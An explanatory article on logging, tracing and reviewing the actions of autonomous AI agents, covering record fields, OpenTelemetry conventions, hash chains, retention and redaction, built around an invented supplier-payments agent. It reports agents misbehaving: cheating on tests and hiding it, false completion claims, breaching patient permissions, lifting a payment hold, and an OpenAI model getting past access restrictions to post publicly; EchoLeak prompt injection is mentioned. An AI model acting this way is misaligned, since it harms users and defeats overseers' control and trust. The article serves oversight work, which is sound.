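# Logging and reviewing the actions of autonomous AI agents

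## What an agent's records are for

Agent logging means recording what an AI system does when it acts through software tools on someone's behalf. People review these records to find out what the system did, whether it followed its instructions, and what, if anything, went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, which already have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses. It defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private information.

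### Agents, actions and runs

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model only produces text, so a second piece of software, called the harness in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), executes the tools and keeps the model going from one turn to the next. Chatbots may also use tools. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot mainly uses them to meet a specific user request, while an agent works in a loop and decides for itself how to complete the task.

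An action is one use of a tool that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) distinguishes between reading, writing and sending messages to users because each can go wrong differently. Reading can breach someone's privacy, writing can break a policy, perhaps irreversibly, and a message can be false.

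A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, edits supplier records (addresses, bank accounts, notes on disputes) and makes payments. The company assigns each kind of action a risk level in advance, based on how much harm the action could do and how easily someone could undo it. Reading an invoice is low risk. Editing a supplier record is medium risk, since a wrong bank account loses no money until a payment is made, and a clerk can restore the old one. Making a payment is high risk because money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered.

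A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the last action. Suppose the instruction is to pay the approved invoices that are due. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and requests its first action, opening an invoice. The harness carries out the request and returns the invoice's text. The model reasons about the text, looks up the supplier's record, checks that the bank account on the invoice matches the one on record, and pays. The bank's software returns a reference number. The model continues with the other invoices until it treats the task as finished, then writes a closing message.

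*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of agents that work on program code, puts the same loop into notation. A run is a sequence

(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

in which each t is a thought, a is the action that follows it, and r is the result that comes back. Each result is there for the next thought to build on, so a misread invoice at step 2 can still be doing damage at step 40. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that develops the Claude models, warns for this reason that mistakes can spread and compound over a run.

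### Transcript and chain of thought

The transcript is the ordered record of a run's instructions, reasoning text, actions, and tool results. Some writers call it a trace or a trajectory. "Log" is a broader term, which Dubois and colleagues use for any record generated by using an AI system, including timestamps and error codes.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as the output of instrumentation, which is code that developers attach to the agent's software to write an entry whenever the model or a tool runs. Events that this code doesn't cover are not logged. Even a detailed log can be inadequate as evidence, according to the survey. One remedy is to record effects alongside requests. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, attaches to each tool call a record of the system activity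 at the time, such as changed files and network traffic. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be to keep the bank's own statement next to the tool's report that a payment succeeded.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. A reviewer can use it as a lead on why an agent did something, but has to check it against the actions and their results, however much it reads like an explanation. Sometimes it is a good explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its strategy of cheating by skipping software tests. But the text may not reflect everything that drove the action, and training can make it less informative. The research behind that example also found that penalising a model for reasoning about this sort of cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI reported that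 it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. Its analyses showed no clear loss in how useful the text was for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it would expect a loss if the training pressure were strong enough.

### Three questions for the reviewer

A reviewer reads a transcript to learn what happened, whether each action was permitted and wanted, and whether another choice would have been better. Answering these questions requires different kinds of evidence.

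What happened is a matter of fact. The transcript, together with the records of the systems that the agent touched, can often settle it.

To judge whether an action was permitted and wanted, the reviewer also needs the instructions and permissions that applied at the time. An action can be permitted but unwanted, as when the payments agent has authority to pay an invoice that the finance manager would have held back because the goods arrived broken. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the customer.

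The hardest of the three questions is whether another choice, such as asking a person or waiting a day, would have been better. Records don't contain the outcome of a choice the agent didn't make, so estimating regret, the measure of how much better the alternative would have been, requires assumptions as well as records.

### Why the final result is not enough

Checking only how the task ended would take much less work than reading the transcript. Anthropic distinguishes between what the agent says at the end and the actual outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, for example, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

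An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed its task. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help patients get care from insurers and clinics. Each model ran each case three times, and fixed software rules, rather than a language model, graded every run. Of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Such claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5.

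Checking the outcome itself catches false claims but can miss side effects of how the agent did the task. Suppose the payments agent receives a valid invoice from a supplier, but the company has put a hold on all payments to that supplier because it disputes an earlier bill. The agent removes the hold from the supplier's record, pays the valid invoice, and puts the hold back. The supplier has received the right sum for that invoice, and its record reads as it did before. But while the hold was off, the company's ordinary payment software also paid the disputed bill. A check on the agent's task would find nothing wrong. The two edits to the supplier's record appear only in the transcript, and the second payment appears only in the bank's records.

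Vasudevan and colleagues measured how often agents reach a correct result by improper means. Their software checked each action as the agent took it, to see whether it was permitted, supported by evidence, or on a list of prohibited actions. In 254 (28%) of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, the agent broke at least one rule. The share rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. In one case, Claude Opus 5 asked a patient who wanted a mobility scooter for permission to deal with his primary care office, and he agreed. About 40 steps later, it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic without his authorisation, passed on his date of birth and insurance number, and cited his earlier consent as if it covered the clinic. Someone who read only the booking would miss this, because the patient appeared to be getting the care he had asked for.

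Reading only the last part of the transcript would not help much either, because in the runs that reached all their outcomes, the median first breach of permission came 42% of the way through. The successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents were not breaking rules to save effort.

Other studies give higher figures, but these need more careful interpretation. Cao and colleagues examined three models on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed violations. A language model did the main judging, so its mistakes affect that range, and the study's manual analysis also found flaws in the benchmark. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores on a successor to the same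 test. One common violation was sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but does not necessarily harm anyone. These counts show that checking outcomes misses many violations, but they are a weak guide to how much harm it misses.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year that had consequences outside testing. The company had set an internal model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a method that significantly improved results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past the restrictions that should have blocked outside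 access. A reviewer with the transcript could see the two conflicting instructions and which one the model had followed, whereas the result alone looked like a success.

### Approval, live monitoring and later review

People can check an agent's actions at three different times, and records play a different part in each.

Approval means that a person or a fixed rule allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, recommends in its framework for agentic AI that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Approval can prevent harm, but the approver usually decides on one action with whatever is known at that moment. If a clerk at the invented company had to approve every payment, she would have seen a valid invoice, the right supplier and the right amount, and she would have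 been correct to approve it. The problem was in the edits made before and after the payment, which carried a lower risk level and might never have reached her.

Live monitoring reviews a run in progress. OpenAI turned to it after finding that a long sequence of individually acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused its long-running model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment, and OpenAI notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original misbehaviour. Such a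 monitor might well have caught the payments agent lifting a hold, paying and restoring the hold, but it would have had to assess the sequence before anyone knew about the second payment.

Later review begins after the run ends, so the reviewer has time to see consequences that appear slowly. The disputed payment might come to light only when the company reconciles its bank statement. In OpenAI's case, the company quickly closed the public submission, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it. A series of later record entries cited it, including one from another company's model, which had picked up the method during its own evaluation. No approver or monitor could have known this when the submission was posted.

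Reviewers can also compare many runs to see whether a missed permission was a slip or part of a pattern. Vasudevan and colleagues ran each model three times on each case, and in 68% of the model-case pairs with any permission breach, the breach occurred in at least two of the runs. In seven of the hard cases, agents reached all the outcomes in 52 runs, but none of those runs was clean, and the permission breaches in each case almost always involved the same permission. That pattern suggests a specific fix, which nobody could have inferred from one transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking similar questions about whole collections of transcripts, such as whether behaviour changed after a certain date. At the invented company, comparing runs would be useful if it showed that the agent lifts every hold it encounters.

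Records can also be used to check the people who oversee an agent. IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. A record of past approvals is the natural place to look for signs of this.

Later review cannot prevent the first harm. By the time anyone reads the transcript, the disputed money has left the account and the supplier may refuse to return it. But review can improve later runs. OpenAI, for example, used the failures it had observed to write new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to do better. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

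Records can serve these purposes only if they are still available when someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues observe that public AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive information such as the chain of thought, which an investigator may need to explain how an attack on an agent succeeded. They therefore set out what developers and the organisations that deploy agents should keep and give investigators on request, starting with activity logs.

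## What to record for each action

Each record should help a reviewer judge what happened, whether the action was permitted and wanted, and whether another choice would have been better. To establish what happened, the reviewer needs the action's inputs and result, and the state of the affected system before and after. Explaining why the agent acted as it did also requires the versions of the model and its instructions, the settings and the reasoning text. To judge whether the action was permitted, the reviewer needs the identity and authority under which the agent acted, the risk level at the time, and who or what approved the action. Comparing the action with other choices requires a list of the options, a link to later outcomes and, if known, the propensity, which is the probability that the system would choose a given option in that situation.

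### A complete record

The record below covers one payment by the hypothetical company's agent, from the run in which the agent lifted the hold on a supplier, paid a valid invoice and put the hold back. In this version of the example, someone must approve every payment. All names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 2207, step 19 |
| Times | 14 September 2026: requested 10:42:05, approved 10:42:50, confirmed by the bank 10:42:52 |
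| Instruction | "Pay the approved invoices that are due," from the accounts manager |
| Input | Pay £4,180 to Harrow Packaging, account ending 3391, for invoice 5512 |
| Result | Success, bank reference B-90417 |
| State before | Invoice unpaid; hold on supplier off since step 18 |
| State after | Invoice paid; hold still off |
| Versions | Agent 3.2, exact model version, standing instructions version 14 |
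| Settings | Temperature 0.2, no fixed seed, list of available tools |
| Reasoning text | "Invoice 5512 is due today. Asking the finance manager about the hold would delay it. The hold is off now, so pay, then restore it." |
| Identity and permission | Acts for the accounts team; may pay approved invoices up to £10,000 and edit supplier records |
| Risk level | High, under version 5 of the company's risk list |
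| Approval | Allowed by a named clerk, who saw the supplier, amount, account and invoice |
| Options | In the reasoning text: pay, or ask the finance manager. Also available: leave the invoice unpaid |
| Propensity | Approval request goes to a clerk 0.9, to the finance manager 0.1; model's probability of proposing payment unknown |
| Later outcomes | 30 September: accounts team finds that other software paid Harrow's disputed bill of £9,600 at 10:43:10 on 14 September |

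### Deleting the fields one by one

A reviewer needs the input to tell how much the agent tried to pay and to whom, and the result to tell whether the payment went through. The bank's reference number lets her find the payment in the bank's records.

She needs the run and step numbers to connect the payment to step 18, where the agent removed the hold. She also needs the times to establish that the disputed bill went out while the hold was off. Otherwise she can't connect the agent to the loss.

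Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Without the state before and after, the record shows only a payment that looks routine. A log of the agent's inputs and outputs doesn't always include these details. For example, the log of an agent that works in a web browser may consist of page snapshots, which might not show whether someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

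Without the versions, nobody can check whether the agent began lifting holds after an update. Ezell and colleagues want the exact model and system version in every incident report, partly so that investigators can group incidents that involve the same system. The settings matter mainly for rerunning the step. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and a seed is a number; reusing it makes the same random choices more likely to recur.

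A reviewer can't tell whether anyone asked for the payment if the record omits the instruction. If it omits the permission, the reviewer knows whose account the agent used but not whether the agent had the authority to make the payment. Checking today's permissions doesn't settle this, because the company may have changed them since. The permission entry in the sample record also helps explain the incident. The agent was allowed to edit supplier records, and the company hadn't specified whether that included lifting a hold.

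The company should store each action's risk level at the time for a similar reason. After this incident, it might move hold changes from medium to high risk. If it then used the updated list to work out the risk levels of past actions, the agent would wrongly appear to have skipped a required approval.

Without the approval entry, no one can tell whether a person, a fixed rule or an auto-approval setting let the payment through. It is easy to forget to record what the approver saw, but without that record a reviewer can't tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on incomplete information, such as the clerk's screen that didn't show the hold.

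If the record leaves out the agent's options, a reviewer has to guess what else the agent could have done, and may assume it had alternatives that it didn't. The harness can list the tools it offered, while the reasoning text shows which alternatives the model mentioned. These aren't the same, so the sample record lists them separately.

Companies will often have to leave the propensity blank, because a model can word the same decision in many ways and the software may not provide a single probability for it. The propensity is easier to record when the harness itself makes a random choice, as it does here when it sends one approval request in ten to the finance manager. Without those probabilities, the company would find it harder to estimate from its logs how a different approval rule would have worked.

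The entry for later outcomes is empty on the day of the payment, and someone has to fill it in when the consequences appear. Otherwise, the record shows a correct payment that a clerk approved, but doesn't show that the company lost money.

### Matching information to causes

A table by Ezell and colleagues matches 18 kinds of information to three kinds of incident cause: the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. According to the table, documentation, change logs and logs from the code around the model are relevant only to the system's design and training. The user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, and information about tools, from their version numbers to their errors, are relevant only to the circumstances of use. The reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such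 as timestamps are relevant to all three. The exact configuration and access to the model are also relevant to all three, and are useful mainly for reconstructing an incident.

The hypothetical company could therefore learn from its supplier database that the hold was off, but not whether the agent had overlooked the reason for the hold, misunderstood it, or understood it and gone ahead. EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues point out that, similarly, public accounts of the attack don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

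The table is a proposal based on reasoning about causes, not a count of what solved past cases, and some of its entries are debatable. For example, a tool's error message might show that the agent continued after a warning, which would be evidence of the agent's error as well as its circumstances.

### Reasoning text as evidence

As Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning text can be unfaithful, leaving out what drove the action. Suppose Harrow's invoice included a threat to stop deliveries, and this threat led the agent to lift the hold. The due date might still be the only reason given in the reasoning text.

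A reviewer can test the explanation by changing the input. She restarts the run from just before step 18 in a copy of the payment system, 20 times with the threat in the invoice and 20 times without it. She keeps everything else the same, including the model version, instructions and settings. If the agent lifts the hold in 16 of the runs with the threat and 3 of the runs without it (invented figures), she has good evidence that the threat influenced the decision, even if the reasoning text never mentions it. She needs many runs because the model's output is partly random. She can't do the test if the company didn't record the version and settings or if the model is no longer available.

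The text can still be good evidence of what the agent had taken into account. In the sample record it mentions the hold, so the reviewer can rule out that the agent never noticed it. She could have concluded much less if the text hadn't mentioned the hold, since an agent can notice something and leave it out. For the same reason, an innocent-looking explanation is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, even though a stated plan to break a rule is strong evidence of a problem when the agent then carries it out. The reviewer can also check the agent's stated plans against its later actions, for example by looking at step 20 to see whether it restored the hold as it said it would.

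Reviewers should be more careful with reconstructed reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a system, Watson, that infers what an agent's reasoning might have been from its observable inputs and outputs. This can suggest explanations when the original text is missing, but the record should label them as another system's interpretation. It should also label any explanation the agent gives after the event, because that isn't the text that preceded the action.

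### What logging systems tend to leave out

In their survey, dated November 2026, Wang and colleagues compare logging systems on ten yes-or-no criteria about where, what and how they record:

- **Where:** whole runs, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or other components.
- **What:** the context of an action, its inputs and results, runtime figures such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions.
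- **How:** capture inside the agent's software, and capture at its boundary with other systems.

The criteria for reasoning and permissions are fairly strict. Storing prompts and responses doesn't meet the reasoning criterion unless the system also records an explicit plan or rationale. Recording which agent acted doesn't meet the permissions criterion unless the log also contains the information that determines whether the action was allowed.

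The survey found that systems commonly record inputs, outputs, runtime figures and context, but record reasoning and permissions less consistently. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily software can obtain each kind of information. Software can often copy inputs and outputs directly as the agent runs, but developers have to make the model's reasoning available and ensure that each action carries its permissions. They also found that systems record communication between agents less consistently than individual calls. If the payments agent asked a second agent to check an invoice, both agents might keep detailed logs that don't show which request led to which check.

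These findings rest on only 16 of the survey's 90 studies, because the others deal mainly with organising or analysing records. The survey also excluded industrial documentation without enough technical detail, so its findings may not describe commercial products well.

But industry guidance can have a similar gap. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends named fields over free text because they are easier to search. It lists seven: timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. The decision rationale field covers reasoning, but no field is specifically for permissions, risk level, approval or the model version. The guidance does warn against logging only errors. An error log of the payments agent's run would be empty, because every step succeeded.

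### Recording inside the agent's software and at its boundary

Instrumentation code records actions from inside the agent's software. AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey, wraps the agent's functions in code that saves their inputs and outputs, along with the agent's reasoning text. Because it runs there, this code can link an action to the right run and step. But if the payments agent wrote and ran a script, the harness might record that the script ran without recording which files it changed.

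Boundary capture records actions from outside the agent, and what it records depends on where the company puts it. A gateway, which passes requests between the agent and other systems, can record each request and the authority behind it, but misses anything that takes another route. Network monitoring shows which machines the agent contacted, though encryption usually hides what the agent sent. The operating system can log the files, programs and connections the agent uses, including ones its developers didn't anticipate.

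AgentSight, another system in the survey, uses eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system. It runs outside the agent and observes both the agent's exchanges with the model and their effects on the computer. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common formats and tools for monitoring software, announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on 30 October. The tool can monitor running Linux applications without changes to their source code, but OpenTelemetry cautions that it can't automatically derive business events or details specific to an application. For the payments agent, it might detect a connection to the bank but wouldn't show that the payment was high risk or that a clerk had approved it.

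Records from the boundary therefore need to be matched to the agent's steps. Wang and colleagues found that only a few systems combine rich internal context with outside observation. AWS suggests using one of its services to record calls to its cloud systems and another to record the agent's reasoning and tool use. Having two sources also helps reveal missing records. OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the gateway shows a payment that the harness didn't record, the company knows that its internal logging has failed or that something bypassed it.

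Even both together would have missed the payment of the disputed bill, because a different program made it.

### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Records from several places are much easier to combine if they share an identifier. Monitoring software often provides one by organising records into traces and spans. A span records one operation's name, start and end times, and other details, called attributes. A trace groups the spans that belong to the same request, and each span can point to the one that started it, so the spans form a tree.

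OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows what this looks like for a coding assistant. The top-level span, `invoke_agent`, covers the agent's work on the request. Its child spans are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool use. In the payments run, lifting the hold, paying the invoice and restoring the hold would be three `execute_tool` spans under the same `invoke_agent` span.

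Unlike a transcript, a trace in this sense may contain none of the text. By default, the assistant in OpenTelemetry's example exports only metadata, such as model names, durations and counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. With those defaults, the sample payment would appear as a tool call with a duration but no amount or payee.

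OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions that standardise attribute names so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the type of operation and the model's provider. They call for the agent's name and version and the requested model when these are available, and recommend recording the temperature and the model that responded. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are optional. This version, which predates a reorganisation in June 2026, lists no attributes for permissions, risk level or approval, so a company that wants these in its spans would have to add its own.

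The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June so that their developers wouldn't have to wait for the main project's release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reported that the conventions were still marked as in development and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

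These changes can make old records harder to search. Greptime notes that release 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software on release 1.36 or earlier keep its current version by default, so a company's logs may contain both names. A search for only one name would then miss some of the agent's actions, so it helps to store the version of the conventions with each record.

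## Keeping records complete, unaltered and lawful

A log can mislead a reviewer even if it includes every field in the sample record. Whole runs may be missing, the software may have cut off long results, or someone may have changed an entry afterwards. These faults often leave no mark on the remaining entries, so a reviewer usually finds them by comparing the log with another source.

### How records fail

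Missing runs are hard to notice because a reviewer sees only the entries that exist. The logging software may have crashed, or the company may have set it to keep only a sample of runs to save money. The company can check for gaps by comparing the log with a separate record of the same activity. This comparison measures coverage, the share of relevant activity that the available records contain. If the bank lists 412 payments by the hypothetical company's agent in September and the log contains 403 of them, coverage for payments is 403/412, or about 98%. Coverage could be much lower for actions that the bank never sees, such as reading an invoice. The company also can't assume that the nine missing payments resemble the others, because a fault that crashed the logging software may have disrupted the agent too.

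Logging software often limits the length of a field. If it keeps only the first 4,000 characters of a 12,000-character invoice, a reviewer won't see an instruction that an attacker hid near the end. Storing the original length next to the text reveals the cut, and so do many entries of exactly 4,000 characters. The harness may also shorten a tool result before the model receives it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't observe all the error messages. They recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of each component, which would let a reviewer compare what the tool returned with what the model received.

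Wrong clocks can make events appear in the wrong order, which can mislead a reviewer about their cause. In the sample record, the ordinary payment software paid Harrow's disputed bill at 10:43:10. If the agent had lifted the hold at 10:41:50, that would seem to have let the payment through. But if the payment software's clock was two minutes fast, it really paid the bill at 10:41:10, before the agent touched the hold, and something else let the payment through. To check the clocks, the reviewer compares the times two systems recorded for the same event, such as the bank receiving that payment. A result that appears to arrive before its request also shows that a clock is wrong. A difference of exactly one hour probably means that one system uses British summer time and the other doesn't.

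A reviewer can find lost links between agents by searching for records whose origin is missing, such as an invoice check with no matching request or a span whose parent isn't in the log. To prevent lost links, one system that Wang and colleagues describe sends delegated work through a shared gateway and keeps an identifier for each delegation as it moves between agents and tools.

A company that changes its logging software may unintentionally lose information when it converts old records to a new format. Wang and colleagues describe a system, FOAP, that uses a language model to convert records from different sources. In tests of a prototype, conversion could succeed less often when the records were more varied. FOAP also keeps the original events, so a reviewer can see what the conversion changed. Detecting a deliberate edit is harder and requires a fingerprint of the record from before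 the edit.

An agent may be able to write to its own log, for instance because the log is a file on the machine where the agent works. It could then damage the log by accident while clearing disk space. The company can check for this by looking at which account wrote each entry, and by using the agent's credentials to try to add, change and delete entries in a test copy. All three attempts should fail. If the agent has instructions to write notes on what it has done, those notes need the same checking as its closing messages.

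### A hash chain on three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called its hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces a number with 256 binary digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as the text's fingerprint.

A hash chain calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

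hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function.

A toy function makes the arithmetic short enough to do by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the record, and keep the last three digits. To turn a record into a number, write the step number followed by 1 for a read, 2 for an edit or 3 for a payment. The chain starts from 500. For the three steps in which the agent lifted the hold, paid Harrow and restored the hold, this gives:

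- Step 18, edit: 31 × 500 + 182 = 15,682, so the hash is 682.
- Step 19, payment: 31 × 682 + 193 = 21,335, so the hash is 335.
- Step 20, edit: 31 × 335 + 202 = 10,587, so the hash is 587.

Someone who wants to hide the lifting of the hold changes step 18 from an edit to a read, which turns 182 into 181.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 18 | 682 | 681 |
| Step 19 | 335 | 304 |
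| Step 20 | 587 | 626 |

A reviewer who recalculates the first hash gets 681, but the log contains 682. If the forger has replaced that hash as well, the mismatch moves to step 19, where the reviewer gets 304 and the log contains 335. The forger therefore has to recalculate every later hash too, which a computer can do almost instantly. The resulting chain (681, 304, 626) is consistent.

A copy of the original last hash, 587, exposes the forgery if it is held by someone the forger can't influence, such as the company's auditor. The same copy would show that someone had deleted step 20, since the remaining chain would be consistent but end in 335. The toy function would still be useless in practice. It has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find a different record with the right hash.

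A chain that passes all these checks doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness had originally logged the lifting of the hold as a read, the chain would have been 681, 304, 626, and the auditor would hold 626.

The chain also does not prove that nothing is missing. If step 18 had never reached the log, the chain would begin with step 19 and its hashes would be 693 and 685, which are just as valid. The missing step number would show the gap if the harness numbered the steps before sending them, but not if the logging service numbered them as they arrived. A missing run leaves no sign in the chains of other runs, so each run needs a number from the moment it starts.

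### Control over the log

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions, usually until a set date. It is meant to prevent edits, whereas a hash chain can reveal them afterward. AWS warns that a company can't rely on an audit trail kept in alterable storage without integrity controls. For records that matter for compliance, it recommends using its S3 storage service with Object Lock in compliance mode.

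Protecting the log works best when different people and programs hold different permissions. The agent's account should have no access to the log. The logging service can add entries, reviewers can read them, and someone outside the team that runs the agent controls deletion. This arrangement fails if the agent runs under an employee's own account, because the agent then has all of that employee's rights. The arrangement also doesn't protect entries before they leave the agent's software, so an agent that can change its own software could stop them from being sent.

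The company therefore also needs to compare its log with an independent source. The bank's list can reveal false entries as well as missing ones. If the log lists a payment that the bank doesn't, the payment may have failed, or the entry may be false. The log and the bank's list can also differ on the amount or the account. A person or separate program should get the statement directly from the bank, because a statement the agent downloaded and saved isn't independent of the agent.

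Other actions have independent records too. The supplier database may keep its own history of changes, and the document store may record who opened an invoice. The only other copy of the reasoning text may be with the company that runs the model, which may not keep it for long.

### How long to keep records

The company discovered the disputed payment after 16 days, but some errors surface only when a supplier closes its annual accounts. Suppose the company had discovered 12 of 20 earlier payment errors within 30 days, 5 more within six months, and 3 after that (invented figures). If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have had none for 8 of the errors, and if it had deleted them after six months, it would have had none for 3. These counts may underestimate the need for long storage because they leave out undiscovered errors, which are harder to confirm once the records are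 deleted.

Privacy is the main argument against keeping complete logs for a long time. The payments agent's transcripts contain names, bank details and correspondence about disputes, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer storage, even before anyone reports an incident, where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions or can use someone's account to make purchases, both similar to the payments agent's work. An extension helps only if someone suspects a problem before the default period ends and the extension stops automatic deletion.

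Storage also costs money, though keeping some types of log for less time than others can reduce the bill. AWS recommends 7 to 14 days for debug logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs, and one to seven years for compliance logs, depending on the regulations. If the hypothetical company produces 8 GB of debug logs, 1 GB of operational logs and 0.1 GB of compliance logs a day, and keeps each type for the longest recommended period, it stores about 458 GB at any time. Keeping everything for seven years would take about 23,250 GB, roughly 50 times as much.

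Retention tiers can separate records that belong together. If the company treats payments as compliance records and edits to supplier records as operational ones, it keeps the entry for the payment to Harrow for seven years, but after 90 days it deletes the entry showing that the hold was lifted. The company could avoid this by keeping every entry in a run for the longest period that any of them needs, but it would then keep more personal data.

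### Redaction

AWS advises companies to remove personal information from log entries before storing them, because otherwise every later use of the log becomes a data protection concern. Ezell and colleagues instead suggest storing complete logs and using redacted ones in incident reports.

If the payments agent's logging software deletes bank account numbers before storage, nobody can later tell from the log whether the agent paid the right account. A compromise is to replace each account number with a code, always the same one for the same account, and store the key to the codes separately with tighter access. A reviewer can then see whether the agent paid a different account from the one on the invoice, without seeing either number. Free text is harder to filter because the model's reasoning may include details such as a supplier's illness or debts, which a search for patterns such as account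 numbers will miss.

Redacting a record after it has entered a hash chain breaks the chain. The company can instead keep personal details, such as account numbers, in a separate store and put in the chain only a hash of those details combined with a secret random number. It can later delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain. If the hash were calculated from the details alone, someone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

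### What model providers keep

A company that uses someone else's model sends the provider much of the transcript, and the provider may keep a copy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic automatically deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. The exceptions are services with longer storage that the customer controls, separate agreements with the customer, enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy, and legal requirements. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept data from detected policy violations for up to two years.

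Different terms apply to consumer plans, including when people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through those plans. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users can delete a conversation at any time, and the company then removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days.

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't store inputs and outputs by default. Ezell and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic offer these agreements to approved customers. They say such an agreement may prevent a fuller investigation of an incident, but that strict eligibility rules could make some incidents, such as misuse, less common. Because the agreement covers only the provider's copy, the hypothetical company could still keep every transcript in its own log, but it would lose the independent copy of the reasoning text.

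Anthropic narrowed this option in 2026. Since 9 June, customers with zero-retention agreements have had to accept storage to use its Mythos-class models, and Anthropic plans to apply the rule to future models with similar capabilities. Customers turn storage on for individual workspaces, which are separate areas of their account, and the agreement still covers the others. Anthropic stores the data for 30 days and promises not to use it for training or any purpose other than safety, according to a passage from its announcement that a commenter quotes in the online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

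None of these periods would have covered the 8 errors that the hypothetical company took more than 30 days to discover, so it would have to rely on its own log for those.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets logging requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. It classifies a whole system by what the system is for, so this label is separate from the risk levels a company gives to single actions. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices.

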